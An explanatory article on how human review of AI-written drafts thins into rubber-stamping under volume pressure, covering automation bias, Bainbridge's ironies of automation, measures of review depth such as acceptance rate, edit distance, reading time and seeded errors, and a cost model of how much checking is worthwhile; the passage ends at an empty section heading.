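# How human review of AI output thins into rubber-stamping under volume and deadline pressure

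## What human review of AI drafts is meant to do

In human review of AI output, a person checks what an AI system has written before anyone relies on it. Lawyers do this with briefs, consultants and analysts with reports, accountants with audit files, editors with articles and translations, and programmers with code. The system produces a draft in seconds or minutes, and a professional then reads it, corrects the errors and approves it under their own name or their firm's. Clients, courts and regulators rely on that approval, largely because language models sometimes state false things in the same tone as true ones. When drafts arrive faster than people can check them, reviewers can end up only glancing at a draft before approving it, which is called rubber-stamping.

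*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), an essay on how to measure the time that AI saves, includes a thought experiment whose numbers are invented but whose situation is familiar from office work. Two analysts use the same AI model to produce a one-page brief with figures from three companies' filings, the financial reports that listed companies must publish. The job takes ninety minutes by hand. The first analyst checks the draft against the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The second only reads the draft and finishes in six. The second analyst looks far more productive on a timesheet, but Lijo argues that this analyst hasn't saved any time yet. Lijo treats the twenty-eight-minute difference as borrowed, because whoever finds the two wrong figures later will have to spend time dealing with them.

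### The steps of a review

A full review of such a brief has five steps. The reviewer reads the draft, traces its claims to their sources, judges its reasoning, corrects any problems, and signs it. Judging the reasoning means checking whether the conclusion follows, whether comparisons are fair, and whether anything that belongs in the brief is missing. By signing, the reviewer tells everyone who later uses the brief that the other four steps took place.

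Both of Lijo's analysts read the draft, so tracing and correcting account for nearly all of the twenty-eight-minute difference between them. *EnterpriseVal* (2026), a study of generative AI in companies, contains a grading rubric that shows what strict tracing involves. The grader first decides whether each sentence makes a checkable factual claim, which headings, questions and explicit recommendations do not. For each claim, the grader looks for support in the permitted sources and marks the claim as fully, partially or not supported. The grader's own knowledge does not count as support. This rule separates tracing from an expert read-through, in which an analyst who knows a company fairly well will accept a revenue figure that is fairly close to the correct one.

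When time runs short, reviewers are most likely to drop tracing first. This is an inference from how much work each step takes and whether it leaves visible evidence, not a measured sequence. Tracing is slow and requires opening other documents, and if the figures prove correct, the brief reads exactly as it would if nobody had traced them. Judging the reasoning has much the same problem and probably goes next, while reading turns into skimming. Reviewers still sign because the work cannot move on without a signature. Corrections do change the text, but reviewers can only correct problems they found in the earlier steps, so an unchanged draft may be perfect or unread. Finding out which requires measures of review depth that are not in the finished document.

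Some errors escape even a reviewer who checks every sentence. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) compares several versions of a literature review that the research team produced with AI help. It reports that the generated text seemed competent at first, and suggests that someone unfamiliar with the field could take it for legitimate scholarship. One version left out eleven of the papers the team had assigned to it. Because an omission like this adds no false sentence to the draft, the reviewer can find it only by comparing the draft with the list of what should be there.

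When people skip reviewing AI drafts, the work also tends to fall to whoever receives them. In the workplace survey *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents (18.9%) described recipients verifying claims or redoing AI work that the sender had not reviewed. One respondent hated receiving AI-generated documents with a note asking the reader to verify their accuracy: "it's as if they're subcontracting the work to ME!"

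### Rubber-stamping, and checking less for good reason

Rubber-stamping is approving output without an examination that could have found any errors in it. An analyst who signs a brief without reading it has rubber-stamped it, even if every figure is right. Misreading one figure while tracing them all is a more ordinary mistake.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), draws a similar line for decisions about people. UK law treats a decision as solely automated if no human had meaningful involvement in it. Under the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a reviewer must be able to influence the decision before it applies and have the authority, discretion and competence to alter it, rather than simply pass on what the system produced. In the ICO's example, a recruiting manager uses software that marks job applicants red, amber or green. The manager has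 been trained to review every score, but concentrates on the green candidates, may look at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers the red rejections rubber-stamped and therefore automated, even though the manager clicked the button.

The example also applies to drafts. The manager had full authority to overturn a red score and properly reviewed the green candidates. The same person can therefore review properly and rubber-stamp in one afternoon, so no job title or written procedure can establish that a particular approval involved a review. The regulator also found that employers could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores when application volume was high.

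Suppose the drafts have become reliable. When the error rate is low enough, the time spent checking outweighs the harm from the errors it would catch. Lijo models this threshold, below which a sensible worker stops checking. A firm that has checked several hundred drafts of one kind, found them clean and moved to spot checks has made a defensible decision, even though most of its drafts now go out unexamined. It has *calibrated trust*, a belief about the AI's error rate that matches the true rate, and it based that belief on drafts that somebody checked. It can also be open about the policy, so that nobody signs for a check that did not happen. A reviewer who feels equally confident because the drafts read well, or because nobody has complained, has no such evidence from checked drafts.

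The two cases are hard to tell apart from outside. In both, reviewers approve drafts faster, edit them less often and approve a larger share of them. The cases differ in how many errors remain in the approved documents, which a record of approvals does not show. Much of the disagreement over what the evidence means is about this difference.

### Automation bias, complacency and Bainbridge's irony

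Two terms from earlier psychological research on people supervising machines in cockpits and control rooms recur in the work on AI. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated system's output despite contrary evidence, or to stop looking for such evidence. *Automation complacency* is slack monitoring of a system that people assume is working, so that they miss failures they would have noticed when doing the job by hand. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, tried to explain the two together and found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. A reviewer with a queue of drafts and other work to do is in a similar position.

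The resulting mistakes are errors of commission or omission, a distinction that *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) applies to generated text. A reviewer makes an error of commission by accepting something incorrect that the AI wrote, as when an analyst passes on a wrong revenue figure. An error of omission is failing to notice a problem that the AI missed, such as a lawsuit that is disclosed in the filings but left out of the brief.

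The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment on this bias, in which 2,784 people labelled material with AI suggestions in front of them. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting took more effort, and when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. The effort result bears directly on tracing, because tracing is a laborious way to disagree with a draft. But labelling is much simpler than reviewing a brief, and the report notes that the strength and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, so the effect may be a different size in a law firm or a bank.

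The classic argument for why supervision goes wrong does not depend on people being lazy. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about industrial plants and flight decks, considers what is left for the human operator once designers have automated everything they can. The operator must watch that the system is working and take over when it is not. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Operators also stop monitoring effectively once a system has run acceptably for a long time. The traditional remedy was to make them keep a log, which fails because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are." Reviewers can likewise complete a checklist without noticing what the draft says.

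The more serious irony is that a company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to confirm that it is doing the job well. If the computer weighs too many factors too quickly for a person to follow, the operator can judge only whether its decisions seem acceptable. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. Operators also get worse at it over time, because unused knowledge fades. The first people to monitor an automated plant are former manual operators relying on skills they built by running it by hand, and Bainbridge doubted that later generations would have those skills.

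Parts of Bainbridge's 1983 paper don't fit documents well. A plant keeps running while the operator thinks, but an analyst can set a draft aside to open the filings, and anyone who can read a filing can confirm a figure in it. Checking a brief is therefore possible in a way that Bainbridge's real-time checking was not. The paper still largely applies in other respects, because checking a brief is tedious, mostly turns up nothing, and requires someone who still knows what a sound brief looks like. The second analyst, who read the draft and liked it, was judging whether it seemed acceptable.

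### Why a draft is harder to check than a recommendation

Many of the older decision aids gave one output at a time, such as an alarm, a diagnosis, or a yes or no. The user could compare it with their own opinion and choose between them. A draft contains dozens of claims, each of which can be wrong separately. In *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (2026), an AI agent compiled dossiers on the impact of ten scholars' research, and two evaluation staff reviewed them. Even with publications excluded from the row-by-row check, the reviewers had 507 findings to check, with a median of 44.5 per scholar and a maximum of 85. If each finding took two minutes, the median dossier would take about an hour and a half.

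If a document makes 45 claims and each independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, there is about a 36% chance that the document contains at least one error. Yet a reviewer who checks the claims will find nothing wrong with about 99% of them, and can easily conclude that the drafts are fine.

Fluency makes errors in AI drafts harder to spot. Writers who are careless with their prose are often careless with their figures too, so readers reasonably treat polish as weak evidence of care. But generated text is polished whether or not the facts are right. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that hallucinations, the usual name for content a model has made up, are often plausible in context and convincing in style, and that readers, especially non-experts, may struggle to spot them without external means of verification.

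The look-alike problem is easiest to see in errors planted on purpose. For *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), researchers altered scientific manuscripts to see what AI reviewers would catch. They changed "a 2.25× speed-up" to "a 2.5× speed-up", and a method that "performs comparably to prior methods" to one that "consistently surpasses all prior methods". The study gives no catch rate for human reviewers. But both altered phrases are as grammatical and confident as the originals, so they lack the obvious signs of failure that Bainbridge wanted from automatic systems. A reader needs the results themselves to know which version is true.

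*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) treats errors in generated text as "relational events" that depend on the reader's habits and thresholds. That seems overdrawn for a misquoted revenue figure, which is wrong whoever reads it, but it fairly describes why the figure gets through review. Programming offers some experimental support. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept code revisions. Labelling a revision as human or AI work had no statistically supported effect, while greater complexity led developers to accept more incorrect revisions. On that evidence, how hard the material is to check matters more than whether the reviewer knows that a machine wrote it.

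### Where the evidence comes from

Software has by far the best records of what reviewers do. A programmer or an AI agent submits a change as a *pull request*, a proposal that someone is meant to review before it joins the main code, and the hosting platform logs who reviewed it, when, and with what verdict and comments. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) used such logs to follow 400 people through 11,429 reviews of AI-written changes over seven months. The reviewers approved more and commented less as they gained experience, which the researchers attribute mainly to habituation, a fall in attention after repeated exposure to acceptable work. The logs had no direct measure of whether the code had improved, and the researchers accept that some of the change may be justified trust. The wording of the comments does not show which explanation is right either. *Beyond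 Lexical Metrics* (2026), which analysed the same number of reviewers and reviews, found no steady decline in the variety or technical specificity of what reviewers wrote. Each reviewer's style did shift, but in its own direction, and the shifts showed up only when the researchers compared sentence embeddings, which represent the meaning of each sentence as a list of numbers.

Programmers, however, report being stricter with AI code. When Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, 61.1% said they require more evidence before approving AI-written changes than human-written ones. If doubts remained, 43.9% would block approval of AI work, compared with 19.4% for human work. The logs and the survey can both be accurate. They cover different people, and reviewers may not apply the standards they state in a questionnaire at the end of a long queue. Reviewers may also start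 out stricter with AI code and relax with experience, which a survey taken at one moment would miss.

The professions keep no comparable records. A partner who approves a memo by email leaves a timestamp and perhaps a "looks good". The evidence from law, consulting, finance, accounting and publishing consists mostly of interviews, surveys and exposed failures, such as court filings that cite cases which do not exist. Interviews and surveys depend on what people will admit, and people find it easier to describe a colleague's failure to read a draft than their own. Exposed failures are firmer evidence, but each came to light because someone later in the process did check. They prove that people skip review, but the rate cannot be calculated from them because nobody has counted the unchecked documents whose errors went unnoticed or that had no errors.

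## How review depth is measured

Review depth is how much of a draft a reviewer examines before approving it, and how closely. Most of this examination can't be observed directly, so anyone measuring it has to rely on evidence such as the verdict, the edits and the time spent. This evidence is easy to misread because it depends on the quality of the draft as well as the reviewer's effort.

### Acceptance rate

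The acceptance rate is the number of drafts that reviewers approve divided by the number they review. It is easy to collect because it requires only a log of verdicts, but one can learn very little from it alone.

An illustration with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that a share *q* of drafts contain an error, that reviewers find the error in a share *h* of those drafts (their catch rate), and that they also reject a share *f* of the sound drafts, through a mistake or a difference in taste. Count a draft as rejected if the reviewer sends it back or has to correct it substantially. Then:

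Acceptance = 1 − *qh* − (1 − *q*)*f*

Here *qh* is the share of drafts that are faulty and caught, and (1 − *q*)*f* is the share that are sound but turned away. The share that reviewers approve with an error still inside is *q*(1 − *h*). Two very different teams can have the same acceptance rate:

| Illustration | Good drafts, careful reviewers | Poor drafts, lax reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with an error (*q*) | 5% | 30% |
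| Catch rate (*h*) | 90% | 28% |
| Sound drafts rejected (*f*) | 5% | 1% |
| Acceptance rate | about 91% | about 91% |
| All drafts approved with an error | 0.5% | 21.6% |

The acceptance rate alone gives a manager one equation with three unknowns, so the two teams look identical, although almost one in four of the documents the lax team approves contains an error.

The acceptance rate is also a poor warning sign, because when most drafts are good, it barely changes even if reviewers stop finding errors altogether. Suppose the careful team gradually stops finding errors but still sends back one sound draft in twenty over tone. Its acceptance rate rises from about 91% to about 95%, which a firm could easily attribute to a better prompt. Meanwhile, the share of drafts that pass review with an error rises tenfold, from 0.5% to 5%.

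The rate at which reviewers use AI drafts also depends on the denominator. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined how 75 health professionals in New York used AI drafts of replies to patients. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. A rate calculated over all drafts would be a fifth of one calculated over answered messages. Use of the drafts rose from 12% to 20% when the health system refined its prompts. That increase may well reflect better drafts, but the rate alone is not enough to tell.

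People also ignore suggestions without deciding whether to accept them. In *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents* (2025), users accepted 136 AI suggestions that answered their own comments, but only 16 that AI agents had raised unprompted. Some users felt overwhelmed by the number of unprompted comments and skipped some. Counting skipped suggestions as rejections would make an overloaded reviewer look more demanding than they were.

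*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that a high rejection rate doesn't prove good review either, and recommends that organisations also examine individual cases. Even the careful team in the table rejects slightly more sound drafts than faulty ones. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which proposes indicators for human review of AI-built software, suggests comparing reviewers' override rate with the machine's measured error rate. A reviewer who never overrides a system known to make errors isn't reviewing. But the two rates can match, at 5% for example, even if the reviewer is overriding the wrong outputs.

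### Edit distance

The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Dividing by length makes documents of different sizes comparable:

Normalised edit distance = Levenshtein distance ÷ length of the longer text

The result runs from 0 for an untouched draft to 1 for a complete replacement. Calculating it requires both the original draft and the final version, but an office that edits drafts in place may have only the final version.

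The translation industry uses a relative of this measure called HTER, for human-targeted translation edit rate. It works with words, and counts moving a run of words as one edit:

HTER = (insertions + deletions + substitutions + shifts) ÷ words in the corrected translation

HTER measures the quality of machine translation by how much translators edit the text when they make only the changes it needs. This works if the translator corrects everything that needs correcting. If translators start letting errors through, HTER falls and the machine appears to have improved. Using edit distance to grade the reviewer requires assuming instead that the quality of the drafts has stayed the same.

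Edit distance is often an unreliable measure of how carefully people review. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026), volunteers edited AI-written audio descriptions, the spoken narration that tells blind viewers what a video shows. They kept 93% of the material in drafts from the better system and 67% in drafts from a weaker one. Normalised Levenshtein distance, a form of edit distance, rose with the time people spent (correlation 0.68), so it partly captures effort. But part of that effort depended on how much the draft needed, so a firm that upgrades its AI model should expect edit distance to fall even if its reviewers are as careful as before.

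Edit distance also weights every character equally. Correcting a revenue figure from 4.2 million to 7.2 million takes one substitution, about 0.003% of a 6,000-word report. Deleting a dull sentence of 120 characters counts for 120 times as much. In practice, the two kinds of change are mixed together. The clinicians in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* corrected apparent factual errors such as medication doses, but also turned paragraphs into bullet lists and moved material between headings.

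Counting additions and deletions separately helps a little to measure review depth. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, doctors reviewing 248 AI-written notes added 18,140 words and deleted only 2,274, and the median note had no deletions. So the doctors were mostly supplying what the AI had left out, but the counts do not show whether they checked the words they kept.

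Template text can also distort the comparison. *Structure for Reading, Prose for Writing* (2026) examined a form that a professional had completed from an AI draft. The finished document shared 26% of its ten-word sequences with the blank form, because both contained the questions. With the questions removed, 20.5% of the professional's answer text also appeared in the AI's, but only 7.9% of the AI's answer text appeared in the submission. Both percentages describe the same overlap, so a reuse figure means little unless the report specifies which text is the denominator.

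### Two studies with very little editing

In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) describe an AI assistant they built for a university's security operations centre, where analysts investigate alerts about possible intrusions. The assistant gathers evidence on an alert and drafts a report. The analyst then closes the case, or ticket, with a report under their own name. For 108 tickets from spring and summer 2026, the researchers compared the draft with the report the analyst filed. Median reuse was 96.7% and mean reuse was 85.5%. Analysts used 35 drafts verbatim, used parts of 63, and wrote ten reports from scratch.

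These percentages need to be read carefully. The similarity score ignores word order, and a report that an analyst writes from scratch still scores about 50% because it names the same addresses and devices as the draft. Cutting text barely lowers the score. In 20 tickets, the analyst kept most of the draft but removed its recommended action, and those reports still had a median score of 97.9%.

Reuse was also a poor guide to agreement. Analysts kept at least some of the AI's text on 91% of tickets, but kept its verdict (benign, uncertain or malicious) on only 67%. They struck out its recommended action on 34 tickets. Many of these changes came from local knowledge. For example, the AI was often unsure about a type of network tunnel that looks suspicious on its own, but the analysts knew students on this campus set up such tunnels all the time. A few changed words could therefore be the most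 important judgement in the report, or they could be an analyst deleting a legitimate warning to close the ticket. The study had no independent check of which verdicts were right.

For the same reason, the study can't show whether checking declined. Throughout the study, the researchers changed the system by adding screenshots of the evidence, revising the standard instructions to the AI and changing the model, while analysts wrote instructions of their own. Median reuse was 98.2% under the analysts' own instructions and 69.8% under the original ones, so reuse could rise because drafts came in the layout that analysts liked. Analysts also chose which tickets to give the AI, and three of the six contributed only eight tickets between them. The researchers take some comfort from an analyst who caught an invented web domain by asking where it had come from, but the number of inventions that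 nobody caught is unknown.

Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, found even less editing. They asked 71 students to look for failures in an AI shopping assistant, once unaided and once with help from AI agents. One agent flagged possible failures in a conversation, and another drafted the student's report on it. Students submitted 150 of the 160 AI-drafted reports without changing a word. One student admitted spending little time thinking about the reports when working with the AI.

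Some of this was probably rubber-stamping, but the median report in the aided condition was only 52 words long, which takes about thirteen seconds to read. Students were also asked to confirm or dismiss the flagged failures before they reviewed the draft, so they may have left some reports unedited because they had read and agreed with them. They chose the same failure category as the flagging agent in 96% of flagged cases, although some complained that it flagged harmless replies. Without an independent judgement of the conversations, it is impossible to tell how much of that agreement was deference. The study also can't show whether review declines over time, because each condition lasted twelve minutes, which is too short for a habit to form and reduce attention, and the researchers did not follow the students afterwards.

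### Time on the document

Time is more informative, at least when it is very short. The calculation is simple:

Implied reading speed = words in the document ÷ minutes spent before approval

Suppose a manager approves a 6,000-word report four minutes after first opening it. The manager can't have read the whole report, because that would require reading 1,500 words a minute. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most between 175 and 300. At those speeds the report takes 20 to 34 minutes. Brysbaert also cites an earlier review which concluded that nobody can read faster than 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding.

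The same figures put a rough limit on how much the manager did read:

Largest share read = reading speed × minutes ÷ words in the document

At 300 words a minute, a reviewer can read a fifth of the report in four minutes. Even scanning for particular words, at the 650 words a minute given in one older theory of reading, would cover less than half. Neither estimate includes time to open a source.

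No single reading speed is the correct threshold. *The Myth of Normal Reading* notes that average rates differ considerably between reading tests, and that people read differently depending on their purpose. A reviewer who knows the subject, or who read last week's version, can reasonably go faster. So the calculation is best kept for extreme cases. Ten minutes on the 6,000-word report would be suspicious, and four minutes rules out a full reading unless the manager read the report elsewhere.

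Open-window time misses reading done elsewhere. A reviewer may print the report, read it in an email preview, or trace its figures in another program. More often, it counts time when nobody is reading, such as when a reviewer leaves the window open during lunch. Users in the collaborative editing study accepted AI suggestions anywhere from less than a second to almost 23 hours after receiving them, partly because some colleagues were working at different times. Banstola and colleagues recorded closing times from 2.2 minutes to about five days, including interruptions and the ends of shifts. Open-window time can therefore rule out a reading when it is very short, but it can't confirm one, however long it is.

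Excluding idle time solves some of these problems but may leave careful reading uncounted. In *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026) measured active editing time on emergency department notes. They started timing when the clinician first typed or placed the cursor in the draft, and excluded any period of more than 60 seconds without keyboard or mouse activity, even if the clinician was reading. They also removed notes that contained text but had zero seconds of editing time, because they considered such values implausible. This is a sensible way to clean up faulty logs, but it might also remove notes that clinicians approved without review, which a study of rubber-stamping would need to include.

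A comparison of each clinician's AI-assisted notes with the same clinician's ordinary notes found no clear difference in active editing time (median difference 0.17 minutes, with a confidence interval from one minute less to about one and a half minutes more). Yet clinicians typed 722 fewer characters in each AI-assisted note. Active editing time includes both checking and rearranging text, so it can't establish whether clinicians spent the saved typing time on checking.

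### Comments and source look-ups

Comments per review is the number of written comments divided by the number of completed reviews. A related measure is the share of silent approvals, those with no comments. Both require a system that attaches comments to individual reviews, as code-hosting platforms do and email mostly doesn't. In Yu and colleagues' software logs, reviewers commented less as they gained experience. But a careful review can produce few or no comments, because the draft may be good or the reviewer may correct the text directly. Comments per review also weights all comments equally, so three about commas count for more than one about a false revenue figure.

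Source look-ups come closer to what matters, because they leave evidence of tracing:

Look-up rate = checkable claims whose source the reviewer opened ÷ all checkable claims in the draft

This requires a list of the claims, a link from each claim to its source, and a log of what the reviewer opened. The log still counts opening a 200-page filing for two seconds the same as finding the right table in it. It can also understate review when evidence arrives with the draft. Once reports at the security operations centre included screenshots, analysts could check many claims without opening anything. They asked the AI for raw evidence only six times across the 108 tickets, which would look negligent on its own. But they added their own screenshots to 51 of the reports, which suggests that they had opened at least one tool in nearly half the cases.

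Look-ups also do little to reveal omissions, since a missing lawsuit has no citation to click on. *For the record*, a review of voice tools that write clinical notes, suggests that omissions may be especially hard for reviewers to spot.

### Seeded errors and independent audits

The catch rate itself is hard to measure on ordinary work, because nobody knows how many errors a draft contained. Seeding gets around this. Someone plants known errors in drafts, and then:

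Catch rate = planted errors found ÷ errors planted

Seeding also gives a rough estimate of how many errors the drafts contained before any were planted. If a reviewer finds 18 of 20 planted errors, the catch rate is 90%. If the same reviewer finds nine genuine errors in those drafts, there were probably about ten, so about one remains. The estimate assumes that genuine errors are as easy to find as planted ones. If the planted errors are easier to find, the catch rate will overstate the reviewer's performance and the firm will underestimate how many genuine errors got through.

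Small tests are also imprecise. A score of 18 out of 20 is compatible with a true catch rate from about 70% to 97%, so a drop to 15 out of 20 the following month might be chance. Reviewers may pay more attention if they know a test is under way. The person running the test also has to make sure no planted error reaches a client. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes a version for approvals of actions by AI agents, as a way to establish whether a system that supposedly needs human approval is in fact running on its own. Testers give reviewers proposals that are materially wrong but harmless, and block the action before it takes effect.

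*Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes also testing reviewers on planted faults without AI help, for comparison. A reviewer who finds the faults unaided but approves them in the normal queue still has the skill but has stopped applying it. A reviewer who fails both tests will need more than extra time and fewer drafts.

An alternative to planting errors is to have someone other than the reviewers look for real ones. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI drafts that found six omissions and one invention, a record of a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Six physicians had each written a final note for that case, and all but the least experienced had removed the invention. The omissions were less clear-cut, because in 21 of 36 comparisons, physicians writing by hand had left out the same item. One invented procedure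 is far too little data to establish a catch rate. But the audit identified the error in the draft independently of what the reviewers did with it, which acceptance rates and edit distances cannot do.

*Accepted with Minor Revisions* used a partial version of the same idea. It measured the edit distance between the text given to authors and their edited version, and collected three independent verdicts on whether each edited abstract did justice to the original. This separates how much people changed from how good the result was, although the verdicts covered general quality rather than the number of errors.

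### Asking people how often they check

Surveys are the quickest but weakest way to measure review depth. *AI Slop Survey* (2026), an article in the accounting trade publication CPA Practice Advisor, reports that 35% of workers rarely or only occasionally review AI output before using it. The figure comes from Resume Now, which sells an AI résumé builder and surveyed 1,012 employed US adults through the polling platform Pollfish in December 2025. The 35% combines 18% who usually trust the output as it is with 17% who review it only when something seems off. Another 25% said they review it most of the time, and 40% said every time.

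It isn't clear who these percentages describe. The answers about reviewing add up to 100%, but 59% of respondents said elsewhere in the survey that they had not used AI tools for work. Either only some of the sample answered the question about reviewing, or people with no AI output to review answered it too. The survey also found that AI plays some role in the working week of 52% of respondents, which doesn't fit easily with the 40% who said they had used it for work.

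Even in a well-run survey, "review" could mean anything from a quick read to a careful check. In Lijo's example of two analysts, the one who read the brief for six minutes and missed both wrong figures could truthfully answer "every time". People may also exaggerate how much they check, and many won't know what they missed. A single survey also can't show a trend. At most, the 35% suggests that a fair number of people will admit to light checking, and it can't be compared with a catch rate.

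### The least that would identify decay

To find out whether review is decaying, a firm needs to observe the same reviewers repeatedly and measure errors independently of them.

Comparisons over time need to follow the same reviewers, because people differ so much in how heavily they edit. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* found that individual physicians changed, on average, between 1.9% and 69.3% of the AI-written words. If two physicians at roughly those extremes each write half of a clinic's notes, the clinic's average is about 36%. If the lighter editor later writes four-fifths of the notes, the average falls to about 15%, although neither physician has changed their habits. The study also had editing figures for only 960 of its 7,545 AI-written notes, and with coverage that partial, a trend could easily come from a change in which notes had figures.

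An independent measure of errors can come from planting errors in drafts or from auditing a random sample of drafts before and after review. Planted errors of similar difficulty, spread over several months, show whether a reviewer's catch rate is falling. An audit shows how many errors the drafts contain and how many get past review, but the sample has to include approved drafts that nobody has complained about. Acceptance rates, edit distances and review times are still worth recording because they are available for every draft and can suggest where to look.

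With both kinds of evidence, a firm can tell a reasonable reduction in checking from a harmful one. For example, if a better model cuts the share of drafts with an error from 30% to 2% while a reviewer's catch rate falls from 90% to 50%, the share of drafts that pass review with an error drops from 3% to 1%. If 30% of drafts still had an error, the same fall in the catch rate would raise the share that pass review with one from 3% to 15%.

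## How much checking a careful reviewer would do

A firm that knows how many errors its drafts contain and how many its reviewers catch still has to decide how much checking is worthwhile. Reviewers who check every draft until they have no doubts left will use up much of the time the AI saved. Lijo's essay about the two analysts, a single-author preprint from October 2026, includes a mathematical model of this decision. The reviewer in the model knows the error rate and tries to minimize total time, including the time other people spend on errors that get through. This reviewer checks less as the drafts improve, so a fall in checking alone doesn't show that anyone is rubber-stamping.

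### What another minute of checking is worth

The model treats checking as a search, with a formula that goes back to a 1946 US Navy report. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is:

Chance of finding the error = 1 − exp(−*V*/κ)

κ (kappa) is the average time a reviewer takes to find an error when there is one. If κ is five minutes, a reviewer has a 63% chance of finding the error within five minutes and an 86% chance within ten. The second five minutes add less because the reviewer has usually found the error already.

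An error that the reviewer finds costs *R* minutes to repair. One that gets through costs *c* minutes later, when someone has to undo the damage, so each catch saves *c* − *R* minutes. If a share *q* of drafts contain an error, the first minute of checking finds one in roughly *q*/κ of them. That minute pays for itself only if *q*(*c* − *R*)/κ is more than one. Rearranging gives the error rate below which checking isn't worthwhile:

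*q*† = κ ÷ (*c* − *R*)

In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes to find, ten to fix, and 600 to unwind if it gets through. The threshold is 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85%. If more drafts than that contain errors, the reviewer should keep checking until only 0.85% of drafts still have an undiscovered one. Beyond that point another minute costs more than it saves. Getting there takes:

Best checking time = κ × ln(*q*/*q*†)

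The results for several error rates are:

| Drafts with an error | Checking time per draft | Catch rate | Drafts approved with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 97% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 0.5% |

The last column stays the same until drafts are good enough to approve unchecked, because the reviewer's stopping point depends only on how much effort an error takes to find and how much harm it does if missed. Until then, a better draft gets the reviewer to that point sooner but leaves just as many errors in the finished work.

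The catch rate falls from 92% to 58% when the error rate drops from 10% to 2%, even though the reviewer is still doing the right amount of checking. A firm that tests reviewers with planted errors could easily mistake the lower catch rate for carelessness. To judge whether a catch rate is too low, the firm needs to know the error rate in its drafts and how much harm a missed error does.

Making errors easier to find improves quality as well as speed. Suppose links to the source of every figure halve κ to 2.5 minutes. At a 10% error rate, the reviewer now needs about eight minutes, and half as many errors get through. At a 1% error rate, the reviewer should check for about two minutes instead of 50 seconds, because each minute of checking now catches more errors.

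The answer also depends heavily on *c*, which the essay doesn't measure. If a missed error wastes one hour instead of ten, the threshold rises to 10%, and drafts with a 10% error rate aren't worth checking. If it wastes a hundred hours, the same drafts are worth about 24 minutes of checking each. So two reviewers can both be right to spend very different amounts of time on identical drafts.

Some evidence suggests that people weigh checking in roughly this way. The people interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) adjusted their oversight to the perceived stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. In the experiments in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), people relied less on wrong AI answers when a correct answer earned a larger bonus. But neither source shows that people choose close to the best amount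 of checking. Some interviewees recalled lapses they hadn't noticed at the time. One began checking properly again only after the AI cited an article that didn't exist, which doesn't look like a calculated choice.

### Believing the drafts are better than they are

Suppose that 10% of drafts contain an error but the reviewer believes only 1% do. The reviewer checks each draft for 50 seconds instead of 12.3 minutes, and spends less time on repairs because the shorter check finds fewer errors. This saves the reviewer a total of 12.3 minutes per draft. But 8.5% of drafts now go out with an error instead of 0.85%, which adds 45.8 minutes of downstream work per draft, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes.

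As long as the reviewer still does some checking, the general formula is:

Minutes lost per draft = κ × (*m* − 1 − ln *m*)

where *m* is how many times too low the reviewer's estimate is. The formula also covers excessive suspicion. A reviewer who thinks the error rate is ten times higher than it is loses only seven minutes per draft, so it is much cheaper to be too suspicious than too trusting.

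The over-trusting reviewer and a well-informed colleague whose drafts really do have a 1% error rate both spend 50 seconds, so their timesheets look the same.

Experience may not reveal the mistake either. A 50-second check has a 15% chance of catching an error in a flawed draft, so the over-trusting reviewer finds errors in about 1.5% of drafts. That seems to fit the belief that 1% of drafts are wrong. To notice the mistake, the reviewer would have to realise that if the belief were true, such short checks would find errors in only about 0.15% of drafts.

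Other work also gives reason to doubt that supervisors learn how good a system is. In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan study a person supervising a machine that makes repeated high-stakes decisions, such as whether to perform a biopsy. ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans* reports their finding that the supervisor's situation can itself prevent them from learning whether the machine decides better. One reason is that people often see how a decision turned out only when they followed the machine. The gap in feedback is somewhat different for drafts, because reviewers learn the error rate by checking, and those who already trust the AI check less and so collect the least evidence against it.

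### An experiment with AI reviewers

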